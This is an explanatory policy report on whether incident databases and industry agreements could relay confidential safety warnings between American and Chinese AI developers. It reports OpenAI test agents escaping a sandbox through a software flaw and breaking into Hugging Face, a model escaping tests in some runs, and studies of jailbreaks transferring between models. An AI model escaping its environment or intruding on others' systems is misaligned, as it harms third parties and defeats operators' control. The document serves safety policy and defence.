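# Could existing AI incident databases and industry sharing agreements carry confidential safety warnings between American and Chinese developers?

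## What would a confidential relay between American and Chinese AI developers have to do?

A confidential relay is a service that takes a safety warning from one AI developer in confidence and passes it to developers in another country. No such service connects the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI systems. If a company in either country finds a dangerous flaw in software that its competitors in the other country also run, it has no agreed way to tell them privately.

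Four existing arrangements collect or exchange information about AI failures, and each might supply part of a relay. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases. Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, companies publicly describe how they manage their systems' risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement for its member companies to share safety information. The American and Chinese governments also agreed in September 2026 to form an official channel for AI incidents, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), though in November it was still a plan.

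### The developers on each side

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. The United States has few of them. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models.

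China has many more developers to reach. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax also maintain model families. New developers can emerge quickly and from unexpected industries. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026, and Gul notes that its model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of that month. An American developer would need a list of dozens of companies, which somebody would have to keep up to date, whereas a Chinese developer could reach most of the American frontier with three messages.

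American companies are ahead. In late November 2026, the best American model scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which gives estimates of the Chinese lag ranging from three to nine months. Dangerous behaviour that comes with greater ability will therefore tend to appear first in American laboratories, and early warnings would probably travel mostly from the United States to China. A relay would be more useful to Chinese developers because it would give them some months of notice. American developers would be harder to persuade to join, since they would get less in return. The imbalance is smaller for flaws in shared software, which a developer in either country may find.

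### Relays, clearinghouses and neighbouring ideas

A relay in the narrow sense only moves messages. A clearinghouse runs a relay and also checks, sorts and stores what it receives, and removes details that would identify the sender. Its staff have to read the warnings to do this, so developers in both countries have to trust the staff.

Much of the relay's work would be deciding which incidents to forward. Asianet Newsable, citing the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their models. Companies run their models hundreds of thousands of times in testing, so even rare misbehaviour produces many incidents. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, though Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could not finish the task any other way. Very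 few such events would justify an urgent warning to a Chinese developer, and if the relay forwarded all of them, recipients would soon stop reading its warnings.

People in the field often use three other terms loosely, and the differences matter here. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published on 12 May, is an attempt to separate them:

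- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It is usually voluntary, runs in both directions and does not wait for a particular event.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body that a defined event has occurred. It runs one way, from company to authority, and usually because a law or order requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The affected company's own technical, legal and security teams do most of this, under time pressure.

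A warning sent through a relay combines features of incident reporting, information sharing and incident response, and does not fit neatly under any of them. A particular discovery prompts it, as with incident reporting, but the sender acts voluntarily and writes to its peers, as in information sharing. The recipients need information that helps them respond to an incident or, preferably, prevent one. The Forum discusses a similar case when it covers near misses and other early signs of trouble. Many of these will fall below the threshold for a formal report, and the Forum considers voluntary sharing channels a better place for them.

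The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will rationally share less if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. In slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. Designers of a relay between American and Chinese developers would have to keep sharing separate from mandatory reporting under both countries' laws.

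### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

One case gives an idea of how long a warning takes when no relay exists. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that carries out many-step tasks on a computer with little supervision.) Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the intrusion peaked from 11 to 13 July.

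Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent, but the company did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI did not know either. According to Forlini, it wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had an internal security alert on 19 July, linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave in August, reports that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked. The two companies already did business with each other, and they established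 what had happened partly through a customer enquiry.

The full accounts came on 26 August, in a technical report by OpenAI (2026) and in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

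OpenAI's agents had got out of their test environment through a flaw in a program that other companies also use. The most useful fact for developers elsewhere was that program's name. OpenAI (2026) described the type of program in its disclosure of 21 July and named it in an update a week later. It was Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. The Dutch national cyber security centre's advisory on the repaired flaws, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (NCSC-NL, 2026), is dated 31 July.

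| Date in 2026 | What became public | Days after 11 July, when the main intrusion began | Days after 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, model unknown | 5 | – |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's and had used a flaw in a program of a certain type | 10 | 1 |
| 28 July | The name of the program | 17 | 8 |
| 31 July | Dutch advisory on the repaired flaws | 20 | 11 |
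| 26 August | Technical reports | 46 | 37 |

A developer that relied on public statements, in China or elsewhere, would have waited 17 days from the start of the main intrusion to learn which program to isolate or repair, and more than six weeks for a proper explanation. Official bodies that pass on public notices can add to the delay. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's national computer emergency team, appeared on 21 July, five days after the notice it summarised.

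A relay would have saved only some of those 17 days, because OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents were responsible. If it had sent a private warning within 48 hours of finding out, developers elsewhere would have had the name of the program by 22 July, about six days sooner than they did. That is a modest gain, but it matters when the flaw is open and other developers may be running similar tests. The larger loss came earlier. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules, but OpenAI acknowledges that the significance of such signs did not reach the people who handled a related security problem in early July. A relay would not fix that kind of failure, though a standing duty to consider warning others might lead someone to ask sooner whether such signs matter.

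The case also shows how far the two countries' industries already depend on each other's products. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, but they refused to process the attack data. It then used GLM-5.2, a model from China's Z.ai that anyone can download and run.

### Seven tests for a relay

An arrangement that is to carry warnings between American and Chinese developers has to pass seven tests.

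1. Reach: developers of both countries may take part. If membership stops at the border, so does the warning.
2. Secrecy: only the intended recipients can read the warning. A flaw that nobody has yet repaired is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so a leak could do more damage than silence.
3. Source protection: neither the recipients nor outsiders can tell who sent the warning. A company that expects a fine, a lawsuit or a bad headline in return for its candour will keep quiet.
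4. Speed: the warning arrives within about two days of the discovery. After that, a recipient may already have run the same test on the same faulty software.
5. Delivery and reply: the warning goes to named people with the authority to act on it, and they can put questions to the sender. An unread message protects nobody, and a short first warning will often need clarifying.
6. Limits on use: recipients may use the warning to protect their systems and for nothing else. Otherwise the sender could be handing a competitor a research result, or a weapon.
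7. Acceptance by both governments: neither government forbids the exchange or punishes companies for joining it. Without that, company lawyers will stop it before it starts, or one capital will shut it down at the first quarrel.

Several of these tests follow from what the Forum has written about sharing among its own members, all Western companies on fairly good terms. It warns that even among them, the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear penalties, liability or a loss of competitive position. It also describes how information fails to reach those who need it because nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it.

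These fears are better founded between the United States and China. The Straits Times article *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones. China called the accusation groundless. Whether or not it is true, an American company would now have to explain to its own government why it was sending technical messages to those firms.

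Official lines between Washington and Beijing may go unanswered when they are needed, which is another reason to take the fifth and seventh tests seriously. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to reopen it, but little traffic followed.

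The tests also conflict with one another. Wider reach makes secrecy harder, since any of the dozens of Chinese developers could leak a warning. A relay might therefore send a warning only to companies that run the affected software, but it would then have to know which software each company runs, and companies do not like to disclose that. Protecting the source is harder for American senders than for Chinese ones. If an American warning concerns very capable agents, Gul's account of the frontier implies about three likely senders. The recipient of an anonymous warning from a rival country may also suspect a trick to make it halt its work. Someone both sides trust would have to vouch for the warning, which is an argument for a clearinghouse over a bare relay.

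Sending a warning quickly conflicts with making it accurate. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR concedes that a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour can take weeks or months, while a narrower early inquiry could supply the basic facts sooner. The Forum similarly says that official reports are unreliable when their deadlines assume a finished analysis. A warning sent within two days can only be provisional, so it would have to be labelled as such, and the relay would have to stay open for later corrections.

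### The test message

Principles of this kind are easy to agree with in general, so it helps to have one concrete warning to try on each arrangement. The following one is invented, though it resembles what OpenAI knew on 20 July:

> A developer in one country finds that its agents can escape a test environment through a flaw in software that developers in the other country also use. It wants to warn them within 48 hours without being named or publishing the flaw.

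The sender may be American or Chinese, and an arrangement passes only if the message gets through in both directions.

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, while an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The test message describes a hazard because no harm has occurred yet. A channel that accepts only incidents would reject the message until the agents had caused harm, for example by breaking into someone's servers.

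A fair objection to a relay is that many flaws will not need one. When a company finds a flaw in another company's software, established practice is to tell the maker privately and let it repair the flaw for everyone. In July, OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which released a fix for all its customers, updated its cloud service and notified the customers who run the program on their own machines. JFrog did not need to know which of them were OpenAI's rivals. A relay that tried to replace this route would make matters worse by telling more people about an unrepaired weakness.

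It leaves some gaps, however. Developers stay exposed while the maker works on the repair, when they could at least pause risky tests or cut the program off from the internet if they knew about the flaw. Some widely used software has no maker with the staff to respond quickly. Most importantly, a software company can notify its customers of a flaw without telling them that an AI agent found it unaided and used it to leave a test environment. An AI developer would find the agent's behavior more alarming than the flaw, because repairing one program does not stop the developer's own agents from looking for flaws in others.

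## What safety information could be passed without strengthening a rival?

A developer can warn a rival about a dangerous flaw in a program without revealing anything about how to build AI. Other safety information is harder to separate from knowledge of how to make models more capable, and some of it would help an attacker. Whether a relay could safely carry a given kind of message depends on what the recipient could do with it.

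Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two ways that talking to a rival can help it. (Track II talks are unofficial meetings of experts, here from the United States and China.) They call the first "proliferation", which means spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use abilities (those that serve harmful as well as beneficial ends). The second, "unintended capabilities disclosure", means letting others learn, against a government's wishes, how capable a country's systems already are. A message can do either without the other. For example, a company that reports that its model can carry out cyberattacks reveals that such a model exists without explaining how to build one. Warnings about flaws carry a third risk because the recipient could use an unrepaired flaw to attack the sender or anyone else who runs the same software.

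### The case against sharing

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, sets out the main objection. Many techniques that make AI systems safer can also make them more capable, so an American company that helps a Chinese one avoid accidents may also help it compete. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give higher-rated ones. The technique can steer a model towards Chinese Communist Party ideology as readily as towards freedom and equality. Developers could also use a test of a model's cyberattack skills to train it in those skills. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. Such designs matter most to developers short of computing power, which include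 Chinese companies because of American export controls.

RAND's other argument applies even to techniques that only improve safety. Better "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously. The comparison is with permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to make an accidental or rogue launch less likely. But American policymakers saw a reason to withhold it from Pakistan, fearing that firmer control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, increasing the overall risk. By the same reasoning, China might put AI into weapons and critical infrastructure sooner if it could control the AI better. RAND fears that this would make China a stronger competitor, or that systems only slightly safer would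 cause a military crisis or an accident that spread beyond China's borders.

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, describe how spreading technical insights could cause harm regardless of which country gains. It could speed up the whole field, leaving less time for safety preparations, and increase the number of developers able to build dangerous systems, any of whom might be careless. They advise organisers of expert meetings to discuss concepts and set guidelines against sharing technical specifics. That works for a meeting, but a warning without technical specifics would often be useless.

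The main reply to these objections is that some information also protects the sender. RAND accepts this, arguing that the United States may want to make its competitors safer in its own interest. A Chinese developer's agents could escape through the same flaw as OpenAI's did and break into an American company, so an American developer's warning to its Chinese competitors would also protect American companies. The Soviet precedent also shows that help can be narrow. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the United States shared only basic designs for the locks in the early 1960s, which were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons.

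Another reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same things anyway. RAND partly agrees but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress accelerates. This argument is good for training techniques but much weaker for software flaws, which usually become public within weeks. A prompt private warning about the Artifactory flaw would have given Chinese developers only about six days' lead over the public.

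The seatbelt argument is also a strong reason to withhold most safeguards but a weak reason to withhold alerts. It concerns measures that make a system dependable enough to use in more places. Details of a safeguard can do that, but an alert usually has the opposite effect, at least for a while, because the recipient has to stop a test or disconnect a program. This is compatible with RAND's suggestion that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and focus on topics such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might even learn something there, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

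### Which areas of cooperation carry the least risk?

Bucknall and colleagues offer a more systematic way to judge what rivals can share. They ask of each area of safety research whether cooperation could:

1. advance the most capable AI systems in the world;
2. improve a rival's capabilities relative to one's own;
3. expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in national infrastructure;
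4. give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a hidden way into a shared system.

They then rate four areas. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Infrastructure is the shared software and hardware that safety researchers use. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safe it is.

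| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

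Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against the latter two. Protocols are rated least risky because they mostly record what all parties already know. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and cover only the risks of cooperation, so an area rated low-risk could still be a waste of time.

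Incident reporting falls under protocols in this scheme, but that gives only limited support for a relay. Bucknall and colleagues mean a common definition of an AI incident and rules on who should receive which details, and RAND means lessons about how to run a reporting system. Neither assesses the risk of passing on an actual warning. Although two countries can safely agree on a blank reporting form, a completed form might describe a working attack, so the four criteria have to be applied again to its contents.

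### Six kinds of message

The table below does this for six kinds of message a developer might want to send. The order, from easiest to hardest to pass, is a judgement based on the four criteria and on how much protection each message offers.

| Message | Protection for the recipient | What it might give away | Suitable for a relay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident is under way | Can check its systems and its own agents | That the sender has detected something | Yes |
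| A flaw in shared third-party software | Can disconnect or repair the program | A means of attack until the maker repairs it | Yes, with a remedy and without the steps of the attack |
| A model has a dangerous capability | Knows what to test for | How capable the sender's models are | Yes, in general terms |
| A jailbreak | Can block it, if it works on the recipient's models | An attack on any model with the same weakness | Only after the sender has protected its own models |
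| An evaluation method | Can find a danger before release | Ways to bring out or train the ability | Only for some abilities |
| Details of a safeguard | Can copy it | A more dependable product, or hints for evading the safeguard | Rarely |

A notice that an incident is under way can be useful even if it gives almost no details. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a notice asking the security team of every frontier developer to check its agents might have led OpenAI to look at its own tests sooner. But if a recipient or its government is behind the intrusion, the notice could give the intruder a chance to cover its tracks. The sender can limit this risk by leaving out how it detected the intrusion.

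A flaw in shared software affects every company that runs the program, whatever models it builds. A warning about such a flaw does well on the first two criteria because the recipient can act on it without learning anything about the sender's AI. It does badly on the fourth because the recipient could exploit the flaw before the software's maker fixes it. The sender probably runs the program too and could be a target, so it would have to protect its own systems before warning anyone.

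Sharing a finding that a model has a dangerous capability gives other developers time to prepare, which would especially help Chinese developers, since their models are behind. But it also shows them what is possible. Guest and Williams warn that a rival could use such knowledge to choose where to invest, or might act more boldly once it was less uncertain about the other country's abilities. Even if a company mentions only that it has begun testing for a certain danger, listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models have come close to it. A Chinese sender would have the same worry about American listeners. But governments have sometimes deliberately revealed their military abilities to calm a rivalry, and formal models of technology races give conflicting results on whether such openness makes a race more dangerous. Disclosure also gives away less when a model is already on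 sale, since outsiders can test it themselves.

Whether an evaluation method is safe to share depends partly on which ability it tests. Evaluators often try to get a model to perform as well as possible, and what they learn can improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. A good test also gives a developer a score to aim for. Guest and Williams therefore distinguish offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to make biological weapons, from evasive ones, which help a model escape human oversight. They consider tests for evasive capabilities safer to share because it is hard to see how a rival could use a model's disobedience to its own operators as a weapon against another country. The escape in the test message involves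 evasive capabilities. But Guest and Williams caution that tests of whether a model can copy itself and act alone could help people build better agents.

Details of a safeguard could offer lasting protection, but they are also the information with the strongest case against sharing. An explanation of how a company checks its models for misuse can make a rival's product more dependable, and it might reveal the models' design or training data. The two countries also disagree about what misuse is. Guest and Williams point out that China requires generative AI to uphold core socialist values, so a method for filtering out dangerous requests could also filter out political ones. They see less risk in sharing techniques for detecting when a model behaves abnormally, because these add little to its performance. Such techniques might be worth sharing at an expert meeting, where nobody faces a two-day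 deadline.

### Do jailbreaks carry over between models?

A warning about a jailbreak helps only if the jailbreak also works on the recipient's models. Researchers have found jailbreaks on one model and tried them on others, with widely varying results.

In early tests, jailbreaks often carried over from one model to another. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which jailbreaks from two open models succeeded more than 45% of the time on Claude-1 and GPT-4, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. In *SoK* (2026), a review comparing many kinds of jailbreak, the kind that carried over best succeeded about 43% of the time on average.

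*JailBound* (2026) is the most directly relevant to passing warnings between the two countries, because its jailbreaks came from a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They worked 20.8% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smaller models that anyone can download were more vulnerable, with success rates from 41.2% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to 56.3% for Yi-6B, made by the Chinese company 01.AI. For a smaller Alibaba model the rate was 41.9%, about the same as for Meta's, so having the same developer as the source model did not predict greater vulnerability.

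How similarly two models represent text internally may better predict whether a jailbreak carries over between them. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the American Llama and Gemma families and the Chinese Qwen family. They tried 10,329 jailbreak attempts on each model and examined 380 pairs. Jailbreaks carried over well between all pairs of highly similar models, while results for dissimilar pairs varied. They also found that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, makes the two more alike and more prone to the same jailbreaks, even when the answers are harmless. If Chinese companies have distilled American models, as the US government alleges, their models may have inherited some of the same weaknesses.

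A difference in language seems to offer little protection against jailbreaks. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that one jailbreak made OpenAI's GPT-4o give unsafe answers 61.0% of the time in English, up from 4.0%, and 61.5% of the time in Chinese, up from 5.5%.

Some evidence on attacks that use images points the other way. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks developed on a small Qwen model had almost no effect on the largest commercial models. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers 24% of the time without the attack and 26% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% to 20%. The researchers attribute this to the difference in size between the models, but they lacked the computing power to test a larger one.

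These percentages can't be compared directly because the studies used different requests and different standards for success. All of the commercial models tested have newer successors, and little of the evidence covers the direction that matters most for a relay, from a leading American model to a current Chinese one. Still, the studies show that jailbreaks carry over between American and Chinese models often enough to take seriously, though too irregularly to assume that any particular one will. Even a rate of one in five would be useful to an attacker who can try many jailbreaks.

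A sender should therefore test a jailbreak on the recipient's models before passing it on. American developers can do this fairly easily for the many Chinese models that anyone can download. A Chinese developer would usually have to try it on an American company's own service, where it might look like an attack. Without a test, the sender could describe the weakness in general terms and let the recipient ask for more. The recipient needs the exact text to check its own models, but anyone who has that text can use it in an attack.

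### One finding written three ways

How much a warning gives away also depends on how the sender writes it. The test message about escaping agents could take at least three forms. The first is a bare alert:

> AI agents being tested at a developer have escaped a closed environment through a flaw in a program that stores software packages. This finding is provisional. Check your own test environments.

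This warning discloses that a developer has agents that can escape, and roughly what kind of program they escaped through. It gives an attacker little help, but it is not very useful to a defender either, because the recipient would have to guess which program to disconnect or stop all its tests. OpenAI's first public statement left other developers in much the same position.

The second form adds a remedy:

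> The flaw is in program P, version 7 and earlier. The maker knows and is working on a repair. Until then, disconnect P from the internet, pause any test in which agents can reach it, and look for unexplained outgoing connections since 1 July.

A warning that names program P lets the recipient protect itself within the hour. The recipient also learns where to look for an unrepaired flaw, and that the sender probably runs P. Naming the program gives away more than it once did, because a recipient with capable agents could set them to search for the flaw. But the recipient would get no working attack, and would learn nothing about how the sender trained its agents or what else they can do.

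The third form is a full technical report. It would contain the agents' logs, each step they took to get out, the instructions and tools they had, their scores on related tests, and the monitoring the sender has since added. Other developers could use it to reproduce the behaviour and look for similar weaknesses in their own test environments. It would also give them a working attack, an evaluation method, a measure of the sender's capabilities and details of a safeguard. Recipients could probably identify the sender from this much detail.

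For a warning within 48 hours, the second form is the best choice. It provides nearly all the immediate protection, and a full report would rarely be ready in time. Some of the risks of a full report shrink later. By the time OpenAI published its report, JFrog had fixed Artifactory, so the steps of the attack were dangerous mainly to customers who had not installed the fix. Information about the agents' abilities could still help a rival after the fix. A sender could leave out the test scores and the agents' instructions and still tell other developers what the agents did and which early signs its staff had missed.

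## Could the public incident databases handle confidential warnings?

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AI Incident Database exist to publish what they collect. Neither can carry a confidential warning today because neither has a way to receive one privately or send it only to chosen recipients. But their operators have already worked on problems that a clearinghouse would face, such as defining an incident, recognizing when two reports concern the same event, and describing an event whose cause is still unknown.

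### How the OECD monitor works

The monitor extracts incidents from the news automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that runs once a day:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes only the events that Event Registry has tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
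2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
3. The same models then classify the individual articles from their full text. If most of an event's articles get a different label from the event itself, the event takes the articles' label.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It works from three articles by prominent outlets.
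5. The system finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it does not, the system creates a new entry.

The OECD gives inconsistent figures for the monitor's scale. Its methodology gives both about 10 and about 30 new incidents and hazards a day, and an OECD post on the monitor's test version mentions 150,000 news sources rather than articles. The exact number matters little for relaying confidential warnings, since every entry comes from published news.

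None of the five steps includes a human reviewer, and the OECD warns that it does not check the accuracy of the articles. Some entries are not about a particular event. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), for example, covers a trend. Its AI-generated summary describes growth of nearly 900% in the volume of deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of people's faces and voices. This may interest a policymaker, but a developer's security team could not act on it.

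The monitor is also too slow for urgent warnings. It processes events that are one to four days old, to give journalists time to cover them. It adds new articles to an entry for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that the system will probably treat later articles as a separate event. News of the Hugging Face incident came out in stages over almost six weeks, so the monitor could easily have created several entries for it.

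The OECD plans to let people submit incidents directly, which would at least remove the wait for press coverage. A September 2025 version of the methodology describes this process as still in development and does not specify who would review submissions. Open submission would not make the monitor confidential, because its purpose is to give policymakers public evidence. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page calls the present monitor "not the final product", but the other planned additions are court rulings and regulators' decisions, which are also mostly public.

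### What press reports leave out

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes' shares of coverage grow over time, some shrink, and others fluctuate.

These patterns measure what journalists write about, and a problem's share of reported incidents can fall while the problem gets worse. Suppose the press reports 50 privacy incidents out of 500 AI incidents in one year and 80 out of 1,000 in the next. Privacy's share drops from 10% to 8%, although the number of reported privacy incidents rises by 60%. Policymakers can therefore use the analysis to see which risks the public is hearing about, but developers cannot use it to learn how common a given failure is, let alone which failures other developers have seen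 in their own tests.

Events that never reach the press are a bigger gap. The OECD accepts that media and academic reports probably capture only a small subset of incidents. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) expect their collection to contain too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language media, and too few from inside private organisations. A relay would deal mostly with events inside such organisations. For example, newspapers had nothing to report when OpenAI's staff noticed the early signs in May.

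Better statistical methods could correct some of these distortions. TIME reported in January 2026 that researchers were working with the AI Incident Database to adapt techniques from disease surveillance for interpreting noisy media reports. This might help separate a real increase in incidents from an increase in press interest. But no statistical method can recover the details of an event that only the company involved knows about.

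### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD has also designed a standard set of questions for incident reports, which any government or organisation can use. To write it, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, compared four existing schemes, including the monitor and the AI Incident Database. They found 88 possible criteria and kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the four schemes, and the other 19 cover important details that those ten miss.

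Only seven fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The severity options begin with "hazard" and "serious hazard", so the form can accept the test message even though the escaped agents have not harmed anyone. The sender would have to say what kind of harm might follow.

The mandatory fields on the submitter and the supporting material cause more difficulty. The first requires the submitter's role, email address and affiliation, which the sender of the test message wants to hide. A clearinghouse could keep these details from recipients while using them to verify the sender and pass on questions. Supporting material is a problem because the most convincing evidence of an escape would be the agents' logs, which might contain a working attack. It would be better to make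 this field optional for urgent warnings.

The table shows how the most relevant fields would suit a private warning. The last column is a judgement based on the test message.

| Field | Required by the OECD? | Use in a private warning |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Yes | Send, without the steps of the attack |
| Severity | Yes | Send |
| Submitter's role, email and affiliation | Yes | Clearinghouse staff only |
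| Supporting material | Yes | Make optional |
| Date of first occurrence | No | Send an approximate date, so that recipients know how far back to check |
| Country | No | Leave out |
| Name and version of the AI system | No | Leave out, since it would identify the developer |
| How independently the system acted | No | Send |
| Action taken | No | Send, as advice to the recipient |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | No | Leave out, at least until the flaw is repaired |

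The form omits several things that the recipient of a warning would need to know. It has a field for the AI system's name and version but none for other software involved, such as Artifactory in the Hugging Face incident. It also has no fields for whether the software's maker knows about the flaw, how certain the sender is, who may read the warning or how long they must keep it secret. These omissions are understandable because Perset and colleagues designed the form mainly to help policymakers learn from incidents, not to tell developers how to respond.

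A relay's designers could base their own message form on the existing form's 29 fields and add the missing ones without asking permission. Perset and colleagues expect other organisations to adjust the existing form, and its licence allows anyone to adapt or translate it if they credit the original.

### How the AI Incident Database works

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, began the AI Incident Database in 2018. A small American non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. The database's *About* page lists three voting board members and two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety organisation UL Research Institutes, provides substantial support, including engineers.

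The database had more than 750 incidents in 2024 (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). By mid-2026 the three most active contributors were credited with 1,151 new incidents, so the total must now be well over a thousand. Atherton had entered 902 of them. Anonymous contributors came second with 156, which suggests that at least some contributors value being able to withhold their names.

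Atherton and McGregor sort what the database receives into several kinds of record:

- A report is a single published source, such as a news article, a court filing or a company statement.
- An incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. This is broader than the definition in the rest of this text, which requires actual harm.
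- An issue is a harm or near harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected. It roughly corresponds to the OECD's hazard.
- A variant is a separate incident that involves the same AI system as a known one, with similar causes and similar harms.

Anyone can submit a report through the website by entering its web address, title, author, date and text, and saying whether it describes an incident or an issue. An editor then looks for an existing record of the same event and, if there is one, adds the report to it. Otherwise, the editor checks that the source describes a specific event and identifies an AI system, that the system helped cause the event, that there was harm or a credible near harm, and that the evidence is adequate. If so, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters and tags the companies, systems and victims involved.

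Whether an event is a near harm or an issue depends on what prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the database counts the event as a near harm and therefore as an incident. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the database usually does not, because the built-in safeguard worked. An AI laboratory would often find this rule hard to apply. For example, if a monitoring program and a staff member both respond to an escaping agent, it may take days to work out which of them stopped it.

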